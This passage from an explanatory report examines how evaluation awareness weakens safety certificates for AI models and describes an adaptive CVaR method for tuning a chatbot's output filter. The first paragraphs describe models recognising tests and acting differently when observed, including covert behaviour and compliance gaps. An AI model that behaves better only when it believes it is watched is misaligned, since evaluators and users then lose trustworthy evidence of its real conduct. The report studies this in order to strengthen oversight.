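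The effect on a certificate depends on which tests the model recognises. If it recognises a random 29 percent of them and never fails in those, the failure rate in testing is only 71 percent of the true rate, and the standard case takes 4,218 clean trials instead of 2,995. At 58 percent, it takes 7,132. But if the model recognises every test in which it would otherwise fail, a clean record of any length provides no evidence about deployment. This is a realistic concern, because the clear cases of Mythos Preview recognising a test were mainly in the most extreme scenarios and in those designed to suggest a test.

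Recognizing a test can change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't always. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers saw more covert behaviour when they removed test-aware passages from a model's reasoning, and less when they inserted them. However, according to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that verbalized awareness had a limited effect, and Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) found a compliance gap above 1 percent in only five of 25 models. A compliance gap is the difference between how often a model goes along with requests when it believes it is observed and when it doesn't. These results are somewhat reassuring about average behaviour, but a gap of 1 percent is ten times the gap needed to use up the limit in the standard case.

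Developers have begun to discount some of their own results for this reason. Anthropic withheld full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it didn't trust them to represent real behaviour, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Adjusting the policy during use

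An operator can react to the shift instead of predicting it. In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) extend their offline tuning of a chatbot's filter by adjusting the cut-off after every answer.

The method keeps two numbers, the cut-off and a threshold x that estimates where the tail begins. After each round it does the following.

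1. Observe the loss X and compute the penalty x + (X − x)+/alpha, as in the minimization form of CVaR.
2. Subtract the step size × (penalty − c) from the cut-off, where c is the target CVaR. A penalty above the target makes the filter stricter, and one below it makes the filter more permissive.
3. Move x to the value that would have given the lowest total penalty in all rounds so far, with an extra cost for straying from the middle of the loss range that keeps x from jumping around.

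The main experiment used alpha = 0.15, a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05. If x stays at 0.05, a harmless answer raises the cut-off by 0.0025 and an answer with loss 0.8 lowers it by about 0.25, so it takes 99 harmless answers to undo the drop.

The guarantee holds for every sequence of bounded losses, even if an adversary chooses each one after seeing the cut-off. After T rounds, the CVaR of all the losses is at most c plus a constant divided by √T. This bound has no failure probability delta because it concerns the losses that actually occurred. The proof requires the operator to observe each loss correctly and to have a fallback with the lowest possible loss, such as declining to answer.

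The constant grows quickly as the tail gets thinner. The proven excess over the target falls below 0.1 after roughly 20,000 rounds at alpha = 0.15, but only after more than 600 million at alpha = 0.01. The method probably does better in practice, but a single loss of 1 in the first 1,000 rounds is enough to reach a limit of 0.1.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on answers from Llama 3.2-3B, again using a toxicity model's scores in place of human ratings. They selected answers so that toxicity stayed stable, rose gradually, or rose with sudden jumps. The realised CVaR settled near the target in all three cases. A fixed cut-off calibrated on the first 1,000 samples kept CVaR well below the target, so the filter was stricter than necessary. The shifts followed a schedule and didn't respond to the cut-off, so the experiment didn't test the strongest adversary that the theorem allows.

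They also used the method to divide a portfolio between the S&P 500 share index and US Treasury bonds from 1991 to 2025. CVaR over the previous 180 days stayed near its target on average but rose modestly during market crises. In both experiments, they left out the first 100 rounds or days, when the method was still adjusting.

Controlling past losses is weaker than giving a guarantee before deployment because good rounds can offset bad ones. Suppose a system runs for 99,900 rounds without a loss and then fails 100 times in a row. The worst 1 percent of the 100,000 rounds contains those 100 failures and 900 rounds without a loss, so the realised CVaR is 0.1, which meets the target. But anyone who used the system in the last 100 rounds experienced a failure. The method also adjusts only after failures happen, which may be acceptable for toxic answers but not for collisions with people.
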